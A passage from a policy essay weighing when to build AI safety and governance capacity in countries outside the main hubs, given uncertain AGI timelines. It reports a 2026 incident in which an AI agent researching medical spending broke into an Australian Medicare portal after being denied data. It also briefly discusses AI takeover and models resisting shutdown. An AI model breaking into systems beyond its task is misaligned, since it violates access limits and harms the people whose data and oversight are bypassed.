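On these odds, a five-year project beats one that pays off immediately if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when finished in time. If there were an even chance of being too late, it would have to do more than twice as much. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), a summary of Wiblin's interview with Ord, suggests that some slow projects would do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives, which would easily make up for either risk of being too late.

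Some projects do grow that much. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined since 2009. When Allan Dafoe told him about "AI governance" ten years ago, Ord had to ask what it meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose two great successes as his examples, and many attempts to start a movement or a field fail. A new group in Accra doesn't need to match them. Doing twice as much good as the alternative would be enough even at the worse odds, though its founders would still need some evidence that it would do that much.

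The 80 percent covers only the risk of finishing late. Ord also sees the field's present neglect as a reason to do direct work now, and thinks this neglect sometimes matters more than the chance that a slower project will miss its deadline. When the interviewer read him Greenblatt's case for short timelines, he admitted he had perhaps focused too much on lateness.

Much of a book's effect may come soon after publication, while an institute helps its government year after year. An institute that opens in 2031 would be in time for transformative AI in 2033, but would have only two years to be useful before then. Ord's 80 percent is therefore too high for institutions, unless governments still need them after that.

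Allowing for these considerations, Ord guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stay with it about half the time. He reasons that someone's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose a good deal of value and still be better. In the interview, he said that about half of the plans that would pay off in the 2030s should give way to quicker ones. He offers no data for this guess, and it supports only about half of slow projects.

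Whether a person should choose faster or slower work probably depends on how much better their first choice is than their second. A graduate who could just as easily join a programme in London as start a student club has little reason to start the club, which is the slower option.

### A later world will be different

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects much of the background to look familiar, with the same American president and mostly the same leading companies. By 2035 the United States will be two presidential terms further on. A financial bubble may have burst and ruined today's leading AI companies. American export controls may have backfired by encouraging China to build a strong chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, cutting the West off from its largest source of chips. The technology may also be unrecognisable, since the transformer, the design behind today's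 language models, was still unpublished nine years before Ord wrote.

Politics could change just as much. Double-digit unemployment might make slowing AI down a popular policy, and the safety community might lose influence because its warnings haven't come true. Ord gives no probabilities for these scenarios. His general point is that nine years is long enough for some large change that nobody planned for, so it doesn't depend on any particular prediction.

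He concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be less keen on plans tailored to current conditions, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments. In the interview he added that national or international projects become more likely to replace companies at the frontier as time goes on. If that happens, a strategy focused entirely on the companies could become largely irrelevant.

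Ord doesn't apply this to the location of safety work, but it seems to follow that some of what makes the hubs valuable may not last. An office near Anthropic, friends on its staff and a test designed for its models are very valuable while Anthropic is among the leaders, but much less so if the most capable systems in 2035 belong to a government programme or a company in Shenzhen. Regional capacity is a form of insurance against such a change, because a team in Nairobi, for example, whose main relationships are with its own government depends less on which company is ahead.

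Building capacity outside the main hubs is only partial insurance against uncertain timelines. Researchers in Berkeley can move too, and many of their skills would be useful anywhere. Regional institutions also depend on current conditions, such as the support of a minister who may lose the next election. If nobody can say in 2026 which countries will matter most in 2035, Ord's argument also gives some reason to build modest capacity in several of them instead of putting everything into one.

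Ord came closest to the regional question when he told 80,000 Hours that attempting a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if timelines were two years, but could be the most important thing to do if they were ten. He was talking about building AI, which raises dangers that a safety institute doesn't. Still, the example shows how much the expected date can affect the value of working in a particular place.

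### Whether people are hedging at all

In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, Michael Dickens agreed that people should plan for a wide range of dates but said they were not hedging well against early arrival. He thinks the field does too much alignment research and too little to delay advanced AI, given that researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time if timelines are short.

Dickens also pointed to his earlier essay, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025). Even if researchers solve alignment, the world will still face misuse, mass unemployment and other dangers from AI. The usual response is to write a research agenda and fund people to work through it. Dickens objects that this assumes there will be time, and he has seen almost no research reports that consider how to solve these problems if there isn't. His own best answer for short timelines is to pause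 AI development.

Dickens and Ord may both be right. A community can constantly call for urgent work while many of its members do research that will take a decade. Settling the matter would require a survey of what people are working on and when they expect it to be useful, and neither has one.

For regional capacity, Dickens's objection counts most against new research centres that would spend years on research without a plan for a short timeline. It counts less against advisers who could persuade their governments to support a pause, although any pause would depend mainly on the US and China. Ord would value the same advisers for a different reason, because he thinks an international treaty against superintelligence would take years of groundwork.

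In the August interview, Ord replied to Greenblatt but did not directly answer Dickens. He agreed with nearly all of Greenblatt's points and thought Greenblatt was right to keep doing what he does, but he objected that the points don't apply to everyone. Ord said that someone with a 50 percent chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 has a very reasonable plan and will have plenty of shorter-term goals along the way.

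He also thinks people avoid slow projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived just before they finished. A writer whose manuscript was at the printer's would be miserable, but might still have made the right decision given the odds. The same goes for an organiser two years into building an institute.

As Wiblin summarises Ord's solution, governments and the safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible period, while individuals specialise in the one that suits them. A student in Lagos, for example, would not have to plan her own career around every possible arrival date. But someone, most likely a funder, would have to notice if nobody or everybody was preparing for the 2030s, and Ord acknowledges that he can't tell which is closer to the truth.

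## The case that regional capacity matters most after transformative AI arrives

Ord's five-year book is worth nothing if it comes out after transformative AI arrives. A national AI safety institute may still be useful then, because a government could need advice and emergency help even more after arrival than before. On this view, regional capacity has to be ready by the time transformative AI starts to affect the country, which may be well after a laboratory builds it.

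The institute in the earlier example is ready in 2036, five years after transformative AI arrives. If the country's hospitals, banks and ministries don't rely heavily on transformative AI until 2035, the institute is only a year late for them, and most of its useful life is still ahead. Its residual value, the share of its full value that it keeps despite being late, therefore depends largely on diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from the laboratory that built it into use across economies and governments.

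Adebayo Mubarak, who works on community building in Nigeria, comes closest to making this argument in *Longtermism and Global AI Governance* (2025). He responds to the objection that scarce money should go to places with leading laboratories, such as Silicon Valley, London and Shenzhen. He agrees that the laboratories would matter most if a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human values, emerged tomorrow. But he thinks that if AI transforms society gradually, the questions of who benefits, who loses and who governs become "just as existential".

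Mubarak says that many experts expect gradual change, but he names none and doesn't estimate how long it would take. His essay therefore explains when regional institutions would matter most without showing that the world will turn out that way. Most other writers on the subject explain only why countries without leading laboratories will be vulnerable or will have little say. They leave open whether an institution that matures late would still help.

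### Detecting failures and responding to incidents

A laboratory can test a model before release, but not in every language or on every hospital's computers. Some failures will appear only in a particular country, where somebody has to notice them, find out what happened and limit the damage.

Australia had a small case of this in June 2026. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

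| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
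| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of its agents' training and evaluation runs. It then waited at least four weeks before sending a report to an address for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The harm seems to have been slight, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records and Services Australia rated the impact as low.

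The dates suggest that more local capacity would have helped most with monitoring. Of the 88 days between the breach and the shutdown of the portal, 83 passed before OpenAI sent its email. A monitoring system that caught the agent in June could have saved nearly all 88 days, and a law requiring companies to report such incidents at once could have saved about a month. A faster response to the email could have saved at most five or six days. OpenAI has since admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), and the incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

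The breach is weaker evidence for national AI safety institutes. Australia had opened one in early 2026, but Services Australia hadn't contacted it by 19 September, when someone in the minister's office asked. The agency's head of information security replied that the first job had been to verify and fix the problem. The portal had been offline for four days by then, so contacting the institute earlier probably wouldn't have sped up the repair. Ordinary cybersecurity staff made the repair, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. A country with less money might sensibly hire cybersecurity staff first. An AI safety institute could work out why the agent broke in when its task was only to research spending, and whether other agents are likely to do the same.

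The incident also complicates the idea of a later deadline. The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of a public model, and nobody in Australia had chosen to adopt it. Slow diffusion delays the harm that a country's own banks and hospitals might do with a new system, but it doesn't protect against an agent that a foreign company runs on the internet. Long before transformative AI arrives, a country may need people who can respond to such incidents, as Australia did in June 2026. An institute that becomes dependable in 2036 would miss the early incidents, though it could help with later ones, which may be far more dangerous.

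Testing in local languages fits the later deadline better. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model that works well in English may do worse elsewhere. Models learn from internet text, which over-represents some parts of the world, and then from human feedback or written principles that carry the cultural assumptions of the people who supply them. One study cited in the paper found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than GPT-3, and attributed the difference to training on human feedback. Both of these early OpenAI models are long out of date, but developers still have to get their text and feedback from particular people and places.

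Local testers can find problems a developer wouldn't think to look for. Brazil's MiJaBench, for instance, tests models for safety failures in Portuguese. Such tests need repeating whenever an important new model comes out, so a team that starts in 2034 can still check the models of 2034. However, it may not be able to get the problems it finds fixed. Abungu and colleagues doubt that further training on local data can do much to change the values a model has already absorbed. If they are right, a late team could warn local users about a bias but would depend on the developer to remove it.

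### Writing rules and negotiating access

A government that writes rules before transformative AI arrives has to guess how people will use it. Kenyan legislators cannot know today whether the most urgent problem in 2035 will be unlicensed AI doctors, automated fraud or the loss of a million clerical jobs. They will understand the problem better once the technology is in use. Regulators will then have to inspect companies, read test results and take offenders to court for as long as the rules last. A regulator that becomes competent in 2036 will have missed only some of this work.

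Abungu and colleagues provide much of the evidence that poorer countries will need such regulators. Their paper, published by a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), is about "highly capable AI", meaning systems that can do economically valuable tasks at or above human level. In 2024 they expected such systems in five to ten years. They describe six dangers for the Global South: economic decline, deadlier armed conflict, longer-lasting dictatorships, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death from misaligned AI.

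An existing economic weakness could make the effects of AI worse. Many of these countries have built their economies on cheap labour and on outsourced work, such as telemarketing and IT services. If AI does that work for less, foreign companies can bring it home, and the country loses export income just when its government needs money to help people adjust. The paper reports that no regulator in the Global South was known to have investigated how people were using AI in its country. It predicts little change soon, because these governments lacked money and AI expertise and had many other priorities.

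These premises seem to support building regional capacity for the period after transformative AI arrives, but the paper's own conclusion mostly favours acting earlier. Abungu and colleagues warn that domestic measures may be of limited use. If a government blocks an online model, people can disguise their location with a virtual private network and still reach it. If it tries to limit the computing power that runs the model, it may not know which data centres to target, and they may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues therefore urge governments to engage before transformative AI arrives, while companies are still developing it, by appointing expert groups on highly capable AI and forming coalitions that can press the companies and Western states.

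Their argument about enforcement is convincing for bans but less so for other rules. A Kenyan bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan needs a Kenyan licence wherever the model runs, and the regulator can threaten to withdraw it. The same applies to hospitals, schools and large employers. Domestic rules could therefore govern much of the legitimate use of transformative AI, but they would do little to stop deliberate misuse, because a criminal with a downloaded model has no licence for the regulator to withdraw.

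Rules against abuse by the state need to be in place before transformative AI arrives. Abungu and colleagues point to concerns that Uganda and Zimbabwe already use AI to monitor journalists and politicians, and note that courts and civil society groups in many countries are too weak to resist. A ruler with constant AI surveillance and weapons that don't depend on soldiers' obedience might stay in power indefinitely. Independent courts have to exist before the ruler gets those tools, because afterwards he would have little reason to allow them. Organisers also take a risk when they build a team that understands AI surveillance, because a government could use that team to carry it out.

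Governments will also have to negotiate for access to AI. A company may offer its most powerful model only to selected customers, or its home government may forbid it to sell abroad. Suppose Indonesia wants to use a restricted model to find weaknesses in its power grid before criminals do. Its officials would have to convince the developer, and probably Washington, that they could protect the model from theft and supervise what it did. This would be easier if Indonesia had a team with a record of safe work. Because companies keep replacing their models, governments would have to negotiate access repeatedly, so a team formed late could still take part.

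However, skill may matter less than alliances. In August 2026, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft American letter to dozens of countries. The letter would exclude them from an American-led AI coalition if they also joined China's framework. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and treats the plan as coercion, but its account of the draft comes from Reuters. By November, Indonesia had already joined the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), so the draft's terms would exclude it however skilled its researchers were. A planner who values regional capacity mainly for access should therefore ask which bloc the country is likely to join.

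To build the governing side of this capacity, Mubarak would fund training and fellowships for policymakers and set up councils on long-term technological risks inside regional bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He expects the objection that these organisations already have too many crises to deal with, and answers that better long-term planning would also help them with climate change and food security. That may be true, but ministers could also ignore a new advisory council's reports for years, and he offers no example of such a council changing a decision.

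### Agreements that other countries will accept

When the countries that build transformative AI make an agreement, other countries' acceptance matters partly for fairness and partly because the agreement may fail without it. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. A company that dislikes the limit can look for a country that never agreed to it. That country's government is more likely to turn the company away if it had a say in the terms and has experts who can tell whether the United States and China are complying.

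Many governments want such a say. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders endorsed, including those of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Germany. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they asked for mandatory testing before companies deploy their most advanced models, for governments to share reports of serious incidents, and for the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set and verify standards. They also asked that countries in different regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted ways to evaluate AI, which is close to a request for regional capacity. But they wanted this so that poorer countries wouldn't fall further behind in benefiting from AI, and they didn't say whether this access would matter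 more before or after transformative AI arrives.

The call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at its launch. Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He welcomed the interest in capacity-building but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

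Later that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also planned a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

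The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This rule would matter if both armies followed it, but *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) reported that neither side had announced a major breakthrough.

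These talks suggest that the most important bargains about AI may involve only two countries. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that one likely reason to use the channel would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Australia's Medicare had this kind of breach, but Australia is not part of the channel. Similarly, if an American agent broke into the Kenyan tax authority, the arrangement as announced would not oblige anyone to tell the Kenyan government.

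Commentators in several countries have objected. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) argues that a private channel between Washington and Beijing does nothing to verify safety, set common standards or include anyone else. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) concludes that the rest of the world, Europe included, has no part in the conversation. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make smaller nations more dependent. These opinion pieces give good reasons to worry about exclusion, but a country could read them as an argument for acting immediately, building slowly or giving up.

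If the United States and China settle the main terms before 2031, an institute that becomes dependable in 2036 will have missed the negotiation. The case for the later deadline is therefore weakest for legitimacy, but it still has some force because the two governments have settled very little. *The Tribune* points out that they have no shared definition of an AI incident, and therefore no agreed threshold for contacting each other about one. Triolo thinks that each country would first need a domestic system that makes companies report incidents, and that the channel between the governments would need technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutes. Working out such details could take years, and other governments might join later. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that China also says it wants the United Nations to have a central role.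 That would give smaller states a formal place in the discussion, though Beijing has yet to show what it would concede to them.

Middle powers, which have some international influence but cannot match the United States or China, might also help the two sides reach agreement. A country on good terms with both could host inspections or test a model when neither superpower trusted the other's results. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes several countries that are keeping ties with both sides. Australia and Singapore signed a declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure AI supply chains, and within days both were discussing AI cooperation with Beijing. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, so Washington had evidently not yet made every country choose. But maintaining ties with two rivals is much easier than getting them to accept a mediator,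 and neither superpower appears to have asked for one.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep meaningful control over their technology if they act together, although none can match the leaders alone. This favours sharing capacity. For example, five small countries that each need to check an American company's safety claims could jointly pay for one good testing team. But the team would have to win the trust of all five governments, and each might want it in its own capital.

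### Takeover and lasting concentrations of power

All of these functions depend on governments still being in charge. If an AI system takes over the world, or a small group uses AI to seize power permanently, a new institute in Accra will be unable to regulate AI or advise a government. Abungu and colleagues fear that misaligned systems may resist shutdown, seek power and even cause human extinction, and that controllable ones may keep dictators in office.

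The strength of this objection depends on how likely a takeover is. Suppose an institution would do all its useful work after transformative AI arrives. If the chance of a takeover by then is 20 percent, the institution's expected value falls by a fifth, so a project that was several times better than the alternative would still be better. If the chance is 90 percent, the institution loses nine-tenths of its expected value, and almost any work that might prevent the takeover looks better.

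Even a modest chance of takeover strengthens the case for prevention, though. If researchers in Berkeley could lower it from 20 to 19 percent, the chance that governments stay in charge would rise from 80 to 81 percent. Every institution that depends on human government, anywhere in the world, would become 1.25 percent more valuable in expectation. Few regional projects could match that. But the comparison depends on whether one more person or another million dollars in Berkeley would noticeably reduce the risk, which is much harder to know than whether a country has anyone to contact about AI safety.

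Part of the reply is that people aren't interchangeable. The civil servant in Jakarta would waste her main advantage by moving to Berkeley. Local capacity may also make takeover slightly less likely. A rogue agent will have more trouble getting the money and computing power it needs if network administrators in many countries can recognise what it is doing, and the Medicare breach shows that even a rich country can miss one. But capacity can help prevent a takeover only if it exists before the attempt, so this argument doesn't support a project that will be ready several years too late.

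Power may end up less concentrated than the objection implies. A dictator could use AI to make his rule permanent in one country while neighbouring democracies survive, and their institutions would still be useful. Better still, capacity-builders could protect courts and newspapers in the vulnerable country, but they would have to do so before anyone has the tools to silence them, which again moves the deadline earlier.

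### A fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If it lasts only months, the time between building transformative AI and depending on it could also shrink, because very capable systems could help install themselves by translating manuals, rewriting old software and training staff in any language. In the earlier example, the country might depend on transformative AI by 2032 instead of 2035, and the institute that becomes dependable in 2036 would be four years late instead of one.

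The usual reply is that AI will be adopted slowly, regardless of progress in the laboratories. A hospital has to find the money, get approval and persuade its doctors before it lets an AI system take over diagnosis, and a ministry may first have to digitize its records. Factories and power stations take years to build. AI can make planning faster and the plans cheaper and better, but that doesn't make cautious officials approve them any sooner.

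The history of the internet in Myanmar, which Abungu and colleagues recount, gives some support to both sides. Less than 1 percent of the population had access in 2011, when the country began to emerge from decades of isolation under military rule. By 2020 about 44 percent did, so more than half were still offline, even though the internet had existed elsewhere for decades before 2011. Yet access spread too quickly for Myanmar's institutions. Social media brought information and business opportunities, but people also used it to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. A safety team that became useful in 2020 would have been too late to prevent much of the harm.

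Transformative AI may well spread faster, since it can run over phones and networks that people already have. Price will matter too. According to the *Brussels Times* article, the Chinese company DeepSeek charges $0.14 to process a million tokens (fragments of text) with its V4 Flash model, whereas OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5, about 36 times as much. On OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, the American share of use fell from around 70 percent to 30 percent in a year. This shows that users change models quickly when a cheaper one will do, and individuals such as a freelance programmer in Dhaka can do so without government permission. It doesn't measure how fast the most advanced AI spreads, because the cheap Chinese models are less capable than the best American ones.

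AI weapons may also spread faster than useful AI services. Abungu and colleagues expect armed groups in poor countries to get advanced AI weapons from foreign backers, or by adapting commercial products as prices fall. They cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supplied drones and other arms to the factions fighting in Sudan. Militias can use such weapons without the procurement reforms that public services may need before they adopt AI. Sudan could therefore face transformative AI on the battlefield years before its hospitals benefit much from it.

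It is therefore reasonable to assume that AI will spread slowly through courts, hospitals and tax offices, but not among criminals, armies and foreign agents on the internet. Someone who fears a fast takeoff can still support regional work, but should prefer a small team that can brief a government next year to a large institute that opens in the 2030s. Such a team might be most valuable in the first months after transformative AI arrives, when ministers know least and other countries' experts are busy at home.

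### AI advisers in place of local experts

A minister in 2036 may not need a national institute if she can ask an AI system. It could draft her regulations overnight, test other models in every language her citizens speak, and watch government networks for intruders. An AI monitor might have caught the Medicare breach within minutes. The concern that AI systems will overtake newcomers applies here too, and the systems have more time to do it. If a country spends ten years training researchers and AI can do their work for a few dollars by the time they are ready, it has wasted most of the money.

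The minister would still have to decide whether to believe the system. Suppose she asks an American company's model whether to accept that company's terms for access to its newest product. The model may give excellent advice, or the company may have trained it, deliberately or by accident, to favour the company's interests. If a Chinese company's model gave the same answer, that would be somewhat reassuring. Agreement would be less reassuring on questions where both companies might prefer the same answer, such as whether small countries should have the right to inspect foreign laboratories.

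This worry may be greatest in some of the countries with the fewest experts. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 global survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. In Brazil, trust in AI was well above understanding of it. Public opinion may have changed since. Officials who already trust AI are more likely to accept bad advice from it. Abungu and colleagues also expect advanced systems to become much better at manipulation as they learn more about their users and come to seem like friends.

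A local expert may not be able to follow the reasoning of a system far more intelligent than she is, but she can still check whether its earlier predictions came true, find out who controls it, and ask whether it gives the government of a neighbouring country the same advice. She can also explain to the minister what the country stands to lose, and she will have to answer for the decision if it goes badly. Other AI systems could help her with the checking, but they can't easily give the minister the confidence of having someone in the room who is on her side.

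This reply supports only some kinds of regional capacity. A country that can rely on AI for technical work may need a handful of trusted advisers rather than a large research staff, so the objection still applies strongly to expensive programmes to train local researchers for the late 2030s. It applies less to placing a few well-informed people in ministries, courts and regulators, whether or not they publish research.

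Neither capable software nor extra money can quickly build a minister's trust in those people. The Medicare case fits this pattern, since Services Australia left Australia's AI Safety Institute, then less than a year old, out of the response for nine days. The agency may have seen the breach as an ordinary cybersecurity problem, so this one incident is weak evidence. But if trust does take years to earn, a country that wants good advisers in 2035 has to start well before then, even if it won't depend on transformative AI until that year.

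## How long regional capacity takes to build

A country that wants trusted advisers by 2035 can't decide when to start until it knows how long it takes to develop them. The earlier example of an institute ready in 2036 assumed ten years. Ten years is also a natural guess for a whole regional ecosystem, meaning a community, a supply of trained people and at least one institution that officials rely on. Nobody appears to have published data supporting that figure for AI safety.

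Estimates vary widely, partly because people measure different things. An organiser may count the months until a group runs its first course, while a historian may count the decades until a field no longer depends on one donor. A planner mostly needs to know the maturation time, which is the number of years from starting work until the capacity can first be relied on. Hardly anyone has measured this.

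### Where a ten-year figure might come from

The closest published statement on how long this takes concerns social programmes. *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (2020), from Bridgespan, a consultancy for charities and donors, advises donors who are building a field to fund it for an extended period, "often at least a decade". This advice is about how long to keep funding a field, which can start doing useful work years before it stops needing donors.

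Open Philanthropy's *New report early field growth* (2017), from the funder now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed eight young fields and movements, from bioethics to animal advocacy. It found that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. This is encouraging for AI safety organisers, who mostly use the same methods, but it doesn't show how many years they should allow. Their own field is too young to provide an answer. In Latin America, the oldest effort dates from 2022, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, so none there has yet run for ten years.

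Technology companies have a longer record. For years Startup Genome, a consultancy that works with governments, told them that a city needs 15 to 20 years to grow a mature startup ecosystem. It reports this pattern in more than 180 cases, including London, Toronto and Stockholm. It now suspects that AI is shortening the process, because the startup ecosystems in a handful of cities have grown from about $1 billion in value to $10 billion in five to seven years. Most cities still take 15 to 20 years. The firm says it can't prove a general speed-up, and it has a commercial reason to tell governments to hurry.

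Some of the causes it describes apply to safety work too. Founders need time to fail and try again, and university graduates need time to gain experience before they return as mentors. But a safety group in Accra can be useful long before it grows into a mature ecosystem, and it doesn't have to create billions of dollars in company value.

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment come closer to a measurement in their study of ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology. For each field, they counted the years from the first deliberate work until it was self-sustaining, by which they mean it could attract money and researchers without relying on a small group of people or funders. Eight fields became self-sustaining, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, a median of 18. The other two still hadn't after 31 and 40 years. Including them raises the median to 22.5 years, since both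 have already taken longer than 26.

Clean meat, grown from animal cells, was the slowest field to develop. Willem van Eelen started working on it in the 1950s. By 2010 the field had a roadmap for large-scale manufacturing and plenty of press coverage, but the Dutch government, a major backer for many years, had recently cut its funding, and Snodin thinks the field could still have faded away. Two years later about 30 laboratories were reportedly working on clean meat. In 2013 Mark Post presented a hamburger at a televised tasting, and Snodin and Kinniment judged that by then the field could survive without any particular donor.

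A field can wait years for government attention and then get it quickly, as quantum computing did. In 1993 it was a small theoretical subject. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that made it strategically important, and by 1996 parts of the American government were holding workshops and asking for research proposals. A serious AI incident might bring similar attention to a neglected safety group, but its founders can't control when one happens.

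These figures are rough, because Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, mostly using Wikipedia and web searches. They also favoured large fields, which may be slow to develop. Inventing a technology is harder than teaching an existing subject in a new city. A group in Nairobi can download its course material from Berkeley, while van Eelen had nobody to copy. So a new group will probably need far less than 18 years to produce its first useful work.

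Latin America's funding record is a warning about financial independence. One condition that Snodin and Kinniment tracked was more than $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accept that a project may fail. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety capacity in Latin America, has given the region an estimated total of roughly $800,000, according to the Latin American survey, which is less than one year of funding at that threshold.

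### Leong's nineteen years

*Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (Leong, 2022) sets out a hypothetical timetable for an AI safety group, covering what has to happen before an outreach programme reaches its full potential. Leong, an organiser, offers no data for any of the stages.

| Stage | Length in years | Years since the group began |
|---|---|---|
| Developing good programmes | 2 | 0–2 |
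| Scaling up | 2 | 2–4 |
| Running the group | 5 | 4–9 |
| The last members become capable researchers | 5 | 9–14 |
| Those members do research | 5 | 14–19 |

The nineteen-year total covers the time until the returns end, when the last people to join finish their five years of research. The group becomes useful well before then. Someone who joins at the end of year two, as soon as the programmes are good, is capable by year seven, so a group that began in late 2026 would have its first capable researchers in late 2033.

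Most of the benefit would come later. If people join at a steady rate over the group's five years, they will have done half of their research by year fourteen, in 2040. If transformative AI arrived after ten years, in late 2036, members who joined at year two would have done three years of research each. Those who joined at year four would have done one, and those who joined after year five wouldn't have started.

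The most doubtful assumption is that training takes five years. One commenter had the impression that many leading safety researchers did strong work almost immediately, or after about a year. If everyone needed only one year, the people who joined at year two would be capable by year three, and the returns would end at year fifteen. Leong also considered the possibility that people need ten years to become effective. In that case, the people who joined at year two would be capable by year twelve, and the returns would end at year twenty-four.

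Leading researchers probably learn faster than most people, so one year is likely optimistic for an ordinary member. On the other hand, Leong wrote before beginners could get help from ChatGPT. The Coefficient Giving staff member quoted earlier thinks many people do useful work within a year of getting involved.

Leong wanted to persuade movement builders to start soon. He argued that the crunch for technical research might be approaching, but that the one for movement building might already have come. A commenter, Thomas Woodside, replied that on short timelines it had already passed. He expected outreach to undergraduates not to matter at all if AGI were five years away. He made an exception for conversations with policymakers, technology executives and established researchers, which run on a different timetable.

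That exemption matters a good deal outside the hubs because a regional organiser can choose whom to teach. A professor in Jakarta who already supervises machine-learning students doesn't need five years to become a researcher. But Leong warned that established people have less time and are less open to new ideas, which is why most outreach goes to the young. Recruiting established people gets results sooner but is harder.

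### A hub in three to six months

A proposal that circulated in 2026 has a much shorter timetable. It would send people who have already founded AI safety organisations to cities that lack a proper hub, such as Seoul, Kyiv or Jakarta. Each visitor would work with a local, who would own the new hub from the start and could receive a competitive local salary. The visitor would bring money and a manual covering everything from finding a venue to running courses. They would leave after three to six months and then check in every week or two.

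The proposal predicts that the hub will be "self-sustaining" when the visitor leaves, but only in the sense that the visitor no longer has to be in the city. Snodin and Kinniment use the same word for a field that would survive the loss of its main funder. A hub in Jakarta could meet the proposal's standard within six months and still close when its first grant ran out.

The author sets out what would count as success:

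- at least four new hubs in a year, working independently with continued guidance
- a fellowship in each hub with at least ten graduates, and local events with at least ten regular attendees
- at least five people from each city accepted into further fellowships or AI safety jobs, thanks to the hub.

These are sensible tests of a community, but a community could pass them all without producing any research or speaking to a minister. Five people leaving for London would satisfy the last one. The schedule is also tight. The hope is that each founder will start three or four hubs a year, which leaves at most four months for each. At six months each, a founder could start only two a year.

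Two existing hubs, in Singapore and Lisbon, were both founded by people from abroad. The Singapore founder worked with a local contact. The Lisbon founder, who also wrote the proposal, found plenty of interested people who had nowhere to go. But the Lisbon hub had not yet run its first fellowship when the proposal appeared, so it hadn't passed the proposal's own test.

One sceptical reader replied that starting a hub takes local knowledge and networks, and that new groups could get a veteran's advice more easily if existing support organisations had more capacity. The local owner would supply some of that knowledge and those networks. The second objection is harder to answer, because the visitor mainly contributes a manual and regular advice, and could provide both by email.

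Organisers may also struggle to find suitable cities. *There should be more AI safety hubs* favours new shared offices but acknowledges that a local movement struggles to grow without an office, and that an office is hard to justify without people to use it. It adds that the people who could set one up well have other valuable things to do. In related advice from 2000, the business scholar Michael Porter told governments to build on industrial clusters that already exist or are emerging, and to wait until some seeds of a cluster have passed a market test before spending money on development. Jakarta has a small seed of this kind, a WhatsApp group of people interested in AI safety.

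The proposal has no results yet. Its author accepts that some hubs may fail and would consider the venture worthwhile even if only half survived. Three to six months may well be enough to rent a room and find a dozen regulars in a city where people are already waiting for a hub, but that timeline isn't evidence of how long those people take to become useful.

### What new groups have produced so far

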